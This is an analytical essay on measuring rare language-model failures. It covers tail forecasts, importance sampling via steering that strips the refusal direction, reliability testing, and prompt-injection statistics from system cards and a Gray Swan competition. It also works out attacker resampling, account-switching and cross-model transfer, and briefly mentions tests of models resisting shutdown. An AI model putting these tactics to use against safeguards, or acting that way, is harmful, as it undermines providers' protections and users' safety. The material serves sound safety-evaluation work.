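Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. One of its main theorems is that if the largest of many independent values settles into a fixed distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. For the Gumbel family, the share of values above s is approximately e^(−(s−c)/d) when s is large, with constants c and d, so its logarithm is linear in s. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with the training of language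 models, which makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it correct. They regard trying more queries as a kind of optimisation similar to training, where the logarithm of the error falls roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power.

Even if the Gumbel family is the right one, the line can curve. The largest of many values from a normal distribution also follows a Gumbel distribution in the limit, but the logarithm of the normal distribution's tail curves downwards. One value in 100 lies more than 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 more than 3.1. A straight line through these two points puts the one-in-a-billion value at 7.7 standard deviations, but the correct figure is 6.0. This kind of error makes forecasts too high, and it grows as they extrapolate further. Jones and colleagues saw this pattern when they used their method to choose between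 two models for generating attack queries.

### Tests on Claude models from 2024

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst-query risk for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal.

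| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, mean error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, mean error in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, mean error in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was better on every measure, but an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

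The log-normal fit was especially inaccurate for behaviour frequency, and its error grew as the test got larger. Moderately underestimating the highest failure probabilities can lead to an enormous underestimate of the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold.

Jones and colleagues forecast p_N, the value that a random query exceeds with probability 1/N. At least one of N random queries exceeds p_N with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63%, so a perfectly accurate forecast would be below the actual highest value about 63% of the time. Their forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. They compare this with 50%, the rate they expect from an unbiased method, but the 63% figure suggests that they overestimate p_N more than that comparison implies. For safety, overestimating is better than underestimating.

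A second set of tests examined whether system prompts make a model choose misaligned actions, such as resisting a temporary shutdown, in questions with two possible answers. For the behaviour frequency on single questions, the mean error was 1.05 powers of ten for the fitted line and 4.10 for the log-normal fit. The two methods were about equally accurate for a score that combined the answers to ten questions.

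### What the forecasts measured

Most of the p(x) values in the misuse tests were probabilities of specific text, rather than of any harmful answer. For the worst-query and aggregate risks, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which they could calculate exactly in a single pass by multiplying its token probabilities, however small the result. For the behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a revealing keyword after the beginning of that sentence. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so the probability of a harmful answer may be far higher than that of the fixed sentence, and its tail may have a different shape.

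They therefore ran a smaller check with actual samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or 500 per query for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a failure. They counted an output as a failure if it contained the keyword. They excluded any substance if at least one query in a first batch of 100 had a failure probability of 50% or more.

The mean error for the worst-query risk was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. (In percentage points, the mean error is 17 in the main text and 12 in the appendix.) The forecasts did better than assuming that the highest value in the test would stay the highest, which gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten. A developer would most want to know about cases where the highest value was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set. The forecast was above 50% in three quarters of these cases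 and missed the rest.

The error of 0.17 isn't comparable with the earlier 1.7, because the highest failure probabilities in this check were often large. Even a forecast of 30% for a true value of 90% is wrong by only half a power of ten. The check also needed at least ten queries with observed failures, because a query with none gets a score of minus infinity. If a model fails less than once in 10,000 samples on every query, taking 100 samples of each would usually produce too few queries with failures to fit a line.

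### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues estimate p(x) for a single query when failures are too rare to sample directly. They use importance sampling, which draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects the estimate for the change.

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives output y to the query, and G(y) the probability that the altered model does. As before, b(y) is 1 if the judge labels y a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by G(y) changes nothing:

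p(x) = Σ P(y) · b(y) = Σ G(y) · [P(y)/G(y)] · b(y).

The right-hand side is an average over outputs of the altered model. A tester can estimate it by drawing r such outputs, y₁ to y_r, and calculating

p̂ = (1/r) · Σ w(y_i) · b(y_i), with w(y) = P(y)/G(y).

Each failure counts as w instead of 1, so a failure that is 5,000 times likelier under the altered model than under the original counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

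Suppose the original model gives harmful instructions with probability 0.01%, half the time as prose and half the time as a numbered list. If the altered model gives each kind 25% of the time, a harmful output of either kind has a weight of 0.00005/0.25 = 0.0002. Among 500 outputs, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is

250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about five million outputs for the same precision, and 500 ordinary outputs would contain no failures 95% of the time.

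The estimate is much less reliable if the altered model rarely writes lists. Suppose it gives harmful prose 49.99% of the time and harmful lists 0.01% of the time. The weights are then 0.0001 for prose and 0.5 for lists. In 95% of tests with 500 outputs, no harmful list appears and the estimate is about 0.005%, half the true value. In nearly all the others, one harmful list appears and the estimate jumps to about 0.105%, ten times the true value. The average over many tests is still correct, but a single test usually underestimates the true value, with no sign of the error in its results.

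### Building the altered model

Angell and colleagues alter the model by activation steering, which changes the network's activations (the numbers it computes) while it processes a query. They record activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often, without retraining.

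Stronger steering produces harmful outputs more often, but it also makes the outputs less like the original model's, so the weights vary more. Two adjustments reduce this difference. One mixes the token probabilities of the steered and original models at each step. The other uses the steered model for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest. The probabilities of the later tokens are then the same under both models and cancel out of w.

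To choose the settings, they generate outputs for a tenth of the requests, using many random combinations of settings. They then pick the combination that gives the highest probability to the harmful outputs, counting each output in proportion to its weight. This is a version of the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. In their tests with 500 samples, the chosen settings gave lower errors than any fixed steering strength they compared.

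### The reported savings

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling mainly on the same five open models and 313 harmful requests as in their experiment with 10,000 samples per request. They report that it matched the estimates from those 10,000 samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in response to 20 leading questions of each type. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

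These comparisons can't confirm the smallest estimates. At a true probability of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time, so the benchmark is very uncertain. The main comparison also left out every request with no failures in its 10,000 samples, which was 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The estimate of 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4 is therefore an extrapolation beyond the range where the method has been checked. Ordinary samples did confirm the estimates for reworded requests, but those probabilities were much higher.

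### Forecasts for unseen queries

Once a tester has estimates of p(x) for many queries, the two kinds of rarity can be combined. If Q(τ) is the share of queries above a threshold, the chance that at least one of N new queries is above it is

1 − (1 − Q(τ))^N.

With Q(τ) = 1% and N = 300, for example, this is 95%.

Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 reworded requests. They estimated Q(τ) from a random 30% of the rewordings and predicted the highest failure probability among samples of the rest. The predictions agreed well with the results, but the test was fairly easy because almost every request had at least one rewording in the 30% used for estimation. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that all of them fell outside that 30% was about one in 7,500. Predicting the results for entirely new requests would be harder.

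They also used the observed distribution of p(x) directly, without fitting a tail. With this method, any threshold above the highest value in the test has Q(τ) = 0, so the predicted chance of exceeding it is zero for any N. Predictions beyond that value require an extrapolation, such as the line of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates as input for that method, which would replace the fixed sentences with actual harmful answers. Errors in the estimates would matter more there than in an average, because the line depends on only ten queries. A query is also more likely to be among those ten if the test overestimated its p(x).

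### Rare inputs to a model without random outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an earlier version of the problem in which the model always picks the most probable token, so only the inputs are random. They used very small models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial sources of input, such as random hexadecimal strings. They tried to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs from each source through each model. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

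One method tested, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that produce the token and then reweights them. Another method doesn't need to find any such inputs. It records the activations just before the output for n inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

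Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton describe how it must fail on a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random. A language model that misbehaves only after a secret password could present a similar problem for any method that has to find failures first.

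Many of the raw estimates in the accuracy comparison were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a tester who needs such a method won't have those true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate their probabilities.

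Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that breaks one rare event into several more common ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes random variations of them, keeps the closest of those, and repeats. If one in ten is kept each round, six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates by the same factor counted about equally, this method had the lowest error on two of the three models and tied with the recombination method on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, so a safety tester may reasonably prefer it even though it is less accurate overall.

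### Reliability of "five nines"

Engineers call a system that works 99.999% of the time "five nines" reliable. Estimating its failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about ten million ordinary samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduce this number by concentrating on the inputs that cause failures.

Researchers turned nine school mathematics problems into templates in which names and numbers can vary, with about 100,000 versions of each. In several cases, a single value caused most of the errors. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one template occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. In one of these failures, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

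Kim and colleagues' method starts by choosing every value with equal probability. After each of ten rounds of tests, it raises the probability of values that occurred in failures. It then weights each failure by the input's original probability divided by its new one, as in importance sampling over outputs. To avoid neglecting other inputs, they drew at least 10% of the final sample from the original distribution, which also limits each weight to at most ten.

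The largest reported saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. In all other combinations of model, template and number of votes, savings ranged from none to a factor of 17. They were largest when failures clustered on a few values, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not help much when failures are spread out.

In this study, a failure occurs when the most common answer among several outputs is wrong, and ties count as failures. If wrong answers to a question usually agree, such failures occur mainly on questions with a failure probability above 50%. The failure rate is therefore close to Q(0.5), which can be far below the per-sample rate for a user who asks once.

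On one template, with 16 votes, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These differences are useful because the three models can look equally good on a standard benchmark, but none of the rates reaches five nines. The figures that do are upper limits of 0.00053%, which Kim and colleagues give for pairs of model and template with no failures in a million draws. This is the ordinary binomial limit at 99% confidence when no failures are observed. The draws reused 16 to 40 stored outputs for each input, so they couldn't include any failure missing from those outputs. A million fresh draws would support the limit better.

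### Access to weights and probabilities

Outside testers can't use Angell and colleagues' method on a closed commercial model, because steering a model requires its weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the ability to write the beginning of an answer and read the token probabilities, but many providers don't offer both. Fitting Jones and colleagues' line requires either those probabilities or many samples.

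The five-nines method works with ordinary outputs, but it requires the exact probability of every input. These probabilities are easy to calculate when the inputs come from a template, but practically impossible to calculate for real traffic. If an automated search finds a question that makes a chatbot fail, nobody knows whether one user in a million or one in a trillion would ask it, so testers can't calculate its weight. In practice, testers can reweight a known model's outputs, but for unknown users' queries they have to sample real traffic or extrapolate from it.

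### Forecasts, not certificates

A certified rate must hold with its stated confidence however failures are distributed. The rule of three meets this requirement under its usual conditions, but the methods above don't.

The forecast of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries, based on a test of 1,000, could be far too low if one query in 20,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. The test has a 95% chance of not including such a query. Its ten highest scores would then be the same as for a model without this weakness, so no analysis of them could reveal it. But 100,000 deployed queries would almost certainly include one, and the worst-query risk would be 100%. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work, but an interval calculated from the scatter around the line wouldn't cover this case.

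Importance sampling can guarantee a lower limit on p(x), but not an upper one. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it is 20 or more times p(x) is at most 5%. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95% lower limit. This limit can show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires an upper limit.

Suppose the largest possible weight is W. For any set of outputs, the original model's probability is then at most W times the altered model's. If a particular kind of failure never appears in r altered outputs, the rule of three limits its probability under the altered model to 3/r, so the limit for the original model is

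3W/r.

W can't be less than 1, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 under both models. Unless we know more about where the failures are, sampling from the altered model can't give a smaller limit than ordinary sampling with the same r. With W = 10, the limit is ten times as large. Angell and colleagues mix the two models' token probabilities, which can make W very large. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, the weight can double with every token and reach about a million after 20 tokens.

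A high forecast is still a good reason to delay a release or investigate further, even if no one has seen a failure yet, but a low one can't replace the clean tests that a certified rate requires. Forecasts may also be needed at scales far beyond those tested. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for query sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a day of ChatGPT's traffic requires extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million.

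Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure p(x) after release, using the highest value so far as a warning signal and updating the forecast as more queries arrive. An operator could then notice when the line begins to bend. But this would give no warning of the phrase in the example, because p(x) is close to zero for every query without the phrase and 100% for the first query that contains it.

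## Attackers who resample until a failure appears

An attacker will look for a phrase that makes the model comply every time, which ordinary users will rarely find by accident. Even if no such phrase exists, he can resend the same harmful request until the model happens to answer it. His chance of success depends on the queries he picks and the number of attempts he can make, so the failure rate for ordinary traffic is a poor estimate of it.

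### What the attacker must be able to do

The usual calculation assumes that the attacker chooses the query, can repeat it, recognises a success, and loses little when an attempt fails. These assumptions are reasonable for someone who types harmful requests into a chatbot from an anonymous account and can check the answers himself, but some of them don't hold in other settings.

An attacker chooses the whole query only if he is the user. In a prompt injection attack on someone else's agent, he writes one email or web page that the agent will read. He usually doesn't know the user's instructions or the agent's tools, so he can't test the exact query beforehand.

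An attacker may also get only one attempt per victim. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that real attackers seldom know the target system and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can send the same email to many people. If 10,000 agents read it and it works on 0.2% of them, about 20 will follow its instructions.

Recognising success is easy for a thief who tells an agent to transfer money, because he sees whether the money arrives. Someone who asks for dangerous technical instructions may be unable to tell correct ones from wrong ones. Suppose each attempt produces a correct answer with probability p, a plausible but wrong one with probability w, and otherwise a refusal. If he trusts the first answer that isn't a refusal, it is correct with probability

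p/(p + w),

however many attempts he is willing to make. With p = 0.1% and w = 0.4%, that is 20%.

Failed attempts can also cost him his account. Suppose the provider bans him after an unsuccessful attempt with probability d. Each attempt then ends in success with probability p, in a ban with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise lets him continue. His chance of succeeding before the ban is

p/(p + (1 − p)d).

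If each attempt has a p = 0.1% chance of producing a failure and a d = 1% chance of getting the attacker banned, he has about a 9% chance of succeeding before he is banned. If he can open new accounts, 32 of them give him a 95% chance, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open an account. Rate limits don't change p, but they slow him down. At 100 attempts a day, the roughly 3,000 attempts needed for a 95% chance take a month.

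### The number of attempts needed

For a fixed query with failure probability p, let E be the average number of attempts until the first success for the attacker. He always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p he is then back where he started:

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p.

To have a 95% chance of success, he needs (1 − p)^k = 0.05, which gives k ≈ 3/p.

| Failure probability of the query | Average number of attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
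|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 3 million |

At one cent per attempt, an attacker would pay about $30 for a 95% chance of getting at least one failure from a query that fails 0.1% of the time, and about $30,000 if the query fails once in a million attempts.

When requests have different success rates, the average number of attempts needed per request is higher than 1/μ. If half of all harmful requests work 10% of the time and the other half 0.1%, μ is about 5% and 1/μ is about 20, but the average number of attempts for a random request is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505. If some requests never work, the average is infinite. An attacker who needs only one of these requests to work can avoid the long waits by switching to another after 50 unsuccessful attempts.

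### What a test can certify against an attacker

A test on ordinary traffic limits the average failure rate μ. Suppose query x makes up a share s of the traffic. Its contribution to the average, s · p(x), can't be larger than μ, so

p(x) ≤ μ/s.

Suppose 7.5 billion clean tests have shown that μ is at most one in 2.5 billion. For a query that makes up a millionth of the traffic, p(x) is then at most 0.04%. For a query rarer than one in 2.5 billion, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't constrain p(x). Attackers can easily write queries that nobody has sent before.

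To learn about attacks, testers have to draw their queries from a source of attacks, such as a red-teaming program (red teams attack a system in order to find its weaknesses). If μ is the average failure rate over that source, the earlier inequality F(k) ≤ kμ limits what an attacker can achieve in k attempts. With n different attack queries, one sample each and no failures, the 95% limit is

F(k) ≤ 3k/n.

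If 30,000 tests produce no failures and each attacker is capped at 100 attempts, an attacker's chance of success is at most 1%. This bound holds whether the attacker repeats one query drawn at random from the source or draws a new one each time. Without a cap, the bound reaches 100% at 10,000 attempts.

The cap has to apply to the person, because an attacker who opens 32 accounts raises the limit from 1% to 32%. The limit also applies to each attacker separately, so if 1,000 people each make 100 attempts, the test allows up to ten expected successes.

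The choice of attack source matters even more. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests of the model against two versions of an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which tried to mislead the model while it operated a computer. When the model ran without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before it acts, the older version succeeded on 0.29% of single attempts and the newer version on 20.0%, nearly 70 times as often. A certificate based on the older attacker would not have held against the newer one.

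### Resampling, new prompts and adaptation

An attacker who resamples one prompt has the same chance p of getting a failure each time, so the formulas above apply. A provider can block this by storing its answer and returning it whenever the identical query arrives, but the attacker can get around that by changing one word.

The attacker can instead draw a new prompt for the same goal from a fixed source for each attempt. The same formulas apply, except that p is now the average over the prompts for that goal.

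An attacker who adapts reads each answer and uses it to improve the next attempt, so the formulas for independent attempts no longer apply. His overall chance of success follows the earlier formula for the steps of an agent's run, with h_i as the chance that attempt i succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. If h_i starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, his chance of succeeding within 50 attempts is 73%, compared with 4.9% if h_i stayed at 0.1%. The limit kμ also fails if the tester measured μ only on first attempts. A tester can still certify a limit for a particular adaptive attacker by treating each complete session of k attempts as one trial. If m independent sessions on new goals contain no success, the chance of success in another such session is at most 3/m.

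A Cisco study, described in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, compared single messages with conversations in which the attacker could react to earlier answers. The conversations averaged 4.8 attacker messages. The third column below shows the highest rate that five independent attempts could produce, given the single-message rate.

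| Model | Single message | Five independent attempts, at most | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 13% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 17% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99.5% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4's failure rate in conversations is about twice what independent attempts could produce, which suggests that adapting helped the attacker. For Claude and Grok, five separate attempts might have worked about as well. Nova Micro failed less often in conversations than on single messages, so the two tests probably differed in more than the number of messages, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of adaptation.

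### Attempt counts in system cards

Anthropic publishes prompt injection success rates for several numbers of attempts. It reports the following rates for Opus 4.6, operating a computer with extended thinking, against Gray Swan's newer attacker, which could refine its attacks over 200 attempts.

| | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without additional safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| With additional safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

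If all scenarios were equally easy to attack, a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would give a 99% chance of at least one success within 25 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others. The safeguards nearly halved the single-attempt success rate but lowered the 200-attempt rate by only about a quarter, because attacks still succeeded at least once in many of the scenarios that became harder.

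All the 200-attempt rates in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, so Anthropic apparently used 14 scenarios, of which 11 failed without safeguards and 8 with them. The exact 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 14 is 49% to 95%. Anthropic says that the scenarios were simplified and that real-world rates would probably be lower.

In the coding test, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts. If that test had 40 scenarios, as the percentages for other models suggest, the upper limit on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed is still about 7%. In later coding tests, Anthropic used a Gray Swan attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios as the test. It succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in 13 of them. Because the attacker changed, these results don't show which model is more robust.

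The Opus 5 card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The last column of the table shows what the second share would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. All figures are for extended thinking without additional safeguards.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all scenarios were alike |
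|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

The coding and computer-use tests have almost the same success rate per attempt, but very different shares of scenarios with at least one success. The 0.54% rate for computer use comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All 15 were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded in 7.5% of attempts. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each, so their true rates could still be as high as about 1.5%.

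A benchmark built by Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers allows comparisons between companies. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 to a single attempt, but ten times as vulnerable within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same 3.1% chance of working, the success rate against Sol within 15 attempts would have been 38%, so its failures are also concentrated in certain scenarios or attacks.

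Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with its rivals'. It tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. That difference should have favoured the rivals. Anthropic reports similar or better results for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than for Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

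Published rates for the same model can change. The Decoder reported 63% for Opus 4.5 when the model came out, but in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic put it at 16.5% after 100 attempts on what appears to be the same Gray Swan benchmark. The difference may be because Anthropic had by then corrected grading errors and stopped including attacks in which the user was the attacker.

Other published figures don't show how risk grows with repeated attempts. Meta's tests of its LlamaFirewall defences on 97 tasks, as quoted by VentureBeat, give only one attack success rate for each condition: 17.6% without the defences and 1.75% with them. Anthropic also reports only an average for some direct misuse, where retrying is easiest. Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious coding requests in a test that sent each of 61 requests ten times. The other 11%, about 67 attempts, could all have come from seven requests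 or been spread over all 61.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A public competition run by Gray Swan produced much larger counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final response gave the user no sign of it.

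Participants made 271,588 different attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 counted as successes. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published success rates are percentages of all attempts, including those that participants did not think worth submitting, and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%), and against Gemini in all 37. Counted by scenario, the gap between the models shrinks from a factor of 17 to a factor of three. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread them evenly, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success.

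Dziemian and colleagues found that total successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is consistent with the slower growth of F(k) in other tests, because the expected number of successes in k attempts is kμ even if they all come from the same few scenarios, while F(k) counts each scenario once.

They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. If we interpret the intraclass correlation ρ as before, as the chance that a failed query fails again, then ρ is about 0.5 or more for prompts in this collection. Most prompts almost never work and a few work reliably, so an attacker gains more from trying new prompts than from repeating one, and can reuse a good prompt after finding it.

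An attacker can also search for a failure on a different model. The 44 rerun attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker could make thousands of attempts on one company's model and then need only one or two on another's, too few for a cap on attempts to stop him. But none of the attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so practising on a weak model that he runs himself may not help him much against a strong one.

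The confidence intervals in the paper are probably too narrow. For example, the success rate against agents that use software tools is 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is calculated as if attempts were independent, but participants made 585 attempts each on average, and the skilled ones succeeded much more often. Across the whole competition, an intraclass correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would make such an interval about 2.6 times as wide.

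Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A less informed attacker would succeed less often. But the rates are averages over 464 people of mixed ability, so the best of them, or a later automated attacker, could succeed more often.

### Do many attempts exaggerate the danger?

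Critics of high attempt counts argue that few real attackers get 200 tries at a system they know in detail. A tester can also make almost any model look unsafe by allowing enough attempts, and judge errors add up over many attempts.

Cisco's researchers, by contrast, argue that real attackers keep changing their approach after a refusal and that single-message tests can't show this, according to SC Media. They want developers to publish results for whole conversations and to review a model by hand if its single-message and whole-conversation rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models tested. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if companies distrust the models' own defences. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* likewise argues that a refusal in one sample may only mean that harmful answers are unlikely, and recommends plotting success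 against number of attempts. It leaves open how much of the rise in success with more attempts comes from harmful answers and how much from incoherent ones that pass the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the confusion to a medical study that reports three-year survival for the old treatment and two-year survival for the new one. Both numbers can be correct without showing which treatment is better. The researchers recommend that testers first specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals matter, and what resources the attacker has. The number of attempts is part of that specification, so a rate reported without it is incomplete.

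An attack method needs to be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts. One study allowed attack methods about 50 attempts per request against Llama 2 7B but gave the unaltered requests a single attempt. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled the same unaltered requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, they got a success rate of 83%. Their judge was not identical, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the extra attempts may explain most of the best method's apparent advantage.

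Even with equal numbers of attempts, a comparison between models can mislead if the judge's error rates differ between them. In another of their examples, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the other outputs for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

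News reports often omit the unit. A VentureBeat headline gave a figure of 31% for hijacking Anthropic's browser agent. In the Opus 5 card, attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios (63%). With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, the two rates fall to 0.08% and 0.8%. An Anthropic chart gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 1.4% against a "Best-of-N" attacker. That name suggests the chance of at least one success in N attempts, but the chart's sample sizes count attempts, so the 1.4% appears to be a rate per attempt.

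The number of attempts over which to measure a failure rate depends on the attack. For someone misusing a chatbot, hundreds or thousands of attempts is realistic unless the provider stops them sooner. For an attack emailed to many strangers' AI agents, the single-attempt rate multiplied by the number of agents is more informative. A developer who publishes the full curve of failure rate against number of attempts lets readers choose the relevant point, though readers would still have to guess how many attempts real attackers make before a provider bans them.

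### Checking and regenerating outputs

The defender can use repetition too. A checker, usually another model, reads each draft answer before the user sees it. If it flags the draft, the system can either refuse or draw a new one. Let t be the share of failures that the checker catches and f the share of safe drafts that it wrongly flags. If the system keeps drawing until a draft passes, the chance that the delivered answer is a failure is

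p(1 − t) / ( p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ).

The table uses t = 90% and f = 1%.

| Failure probability of one draft | Refuse after the first flag | Draw up to three drafts | Draw until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% | 100% |

Regenerating a flagged draft is nearly as safe as refusing for ordinary queries, and the user gets an answer. It is much less safe for a query that always produces a failure, because the system keeps resampling for the attacker until the checker misses one. A cap of two or three drafts keeps most of the benefit for ordinary users, but the system should refuse after the first flag if an attack seems likely.

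A provider can also use flags to identify an attacker. Suppose a checker catches 90% of failures and the provider bans an account after three caught failures. The attacker gets a harmful answer before being banned with probability 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%, however small the per-sample failure rate p is. With a smaller p, he just needs more attempts to reach either outcome.

These calculations assume that the checker's misses are independent and that it has the same chance of catching every failure. Suppose it always misses failures on 10% of queries and always catches them on the rest. If p = 1% and an attacker sends one query 1,000 times, his chance of getting a failure past the checker is 10%, compared with 63% if the misses are random. If he sends a new query each time, his chance is 63% in both cases. But once he has found a query on which the checker always misses failures, one attempt in 100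 succeeds from then on, instead of one in 1,000.

Developers often combine several checks in the hope that their misses are independent. Anthropic claims this independence for the safeguards in its browser products, where one layer inspects incoming data and another blocks dangerous outgoing actions. Layers that work at different points aren't necessarily independent, since a cleverly worded attack could get past both. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios with both layers active. For similar scenarios and attackers, this means the chance of any success in ten attempts is at most about 2.3%. To test independence, Anthropic would also have to measure each layer on its own.

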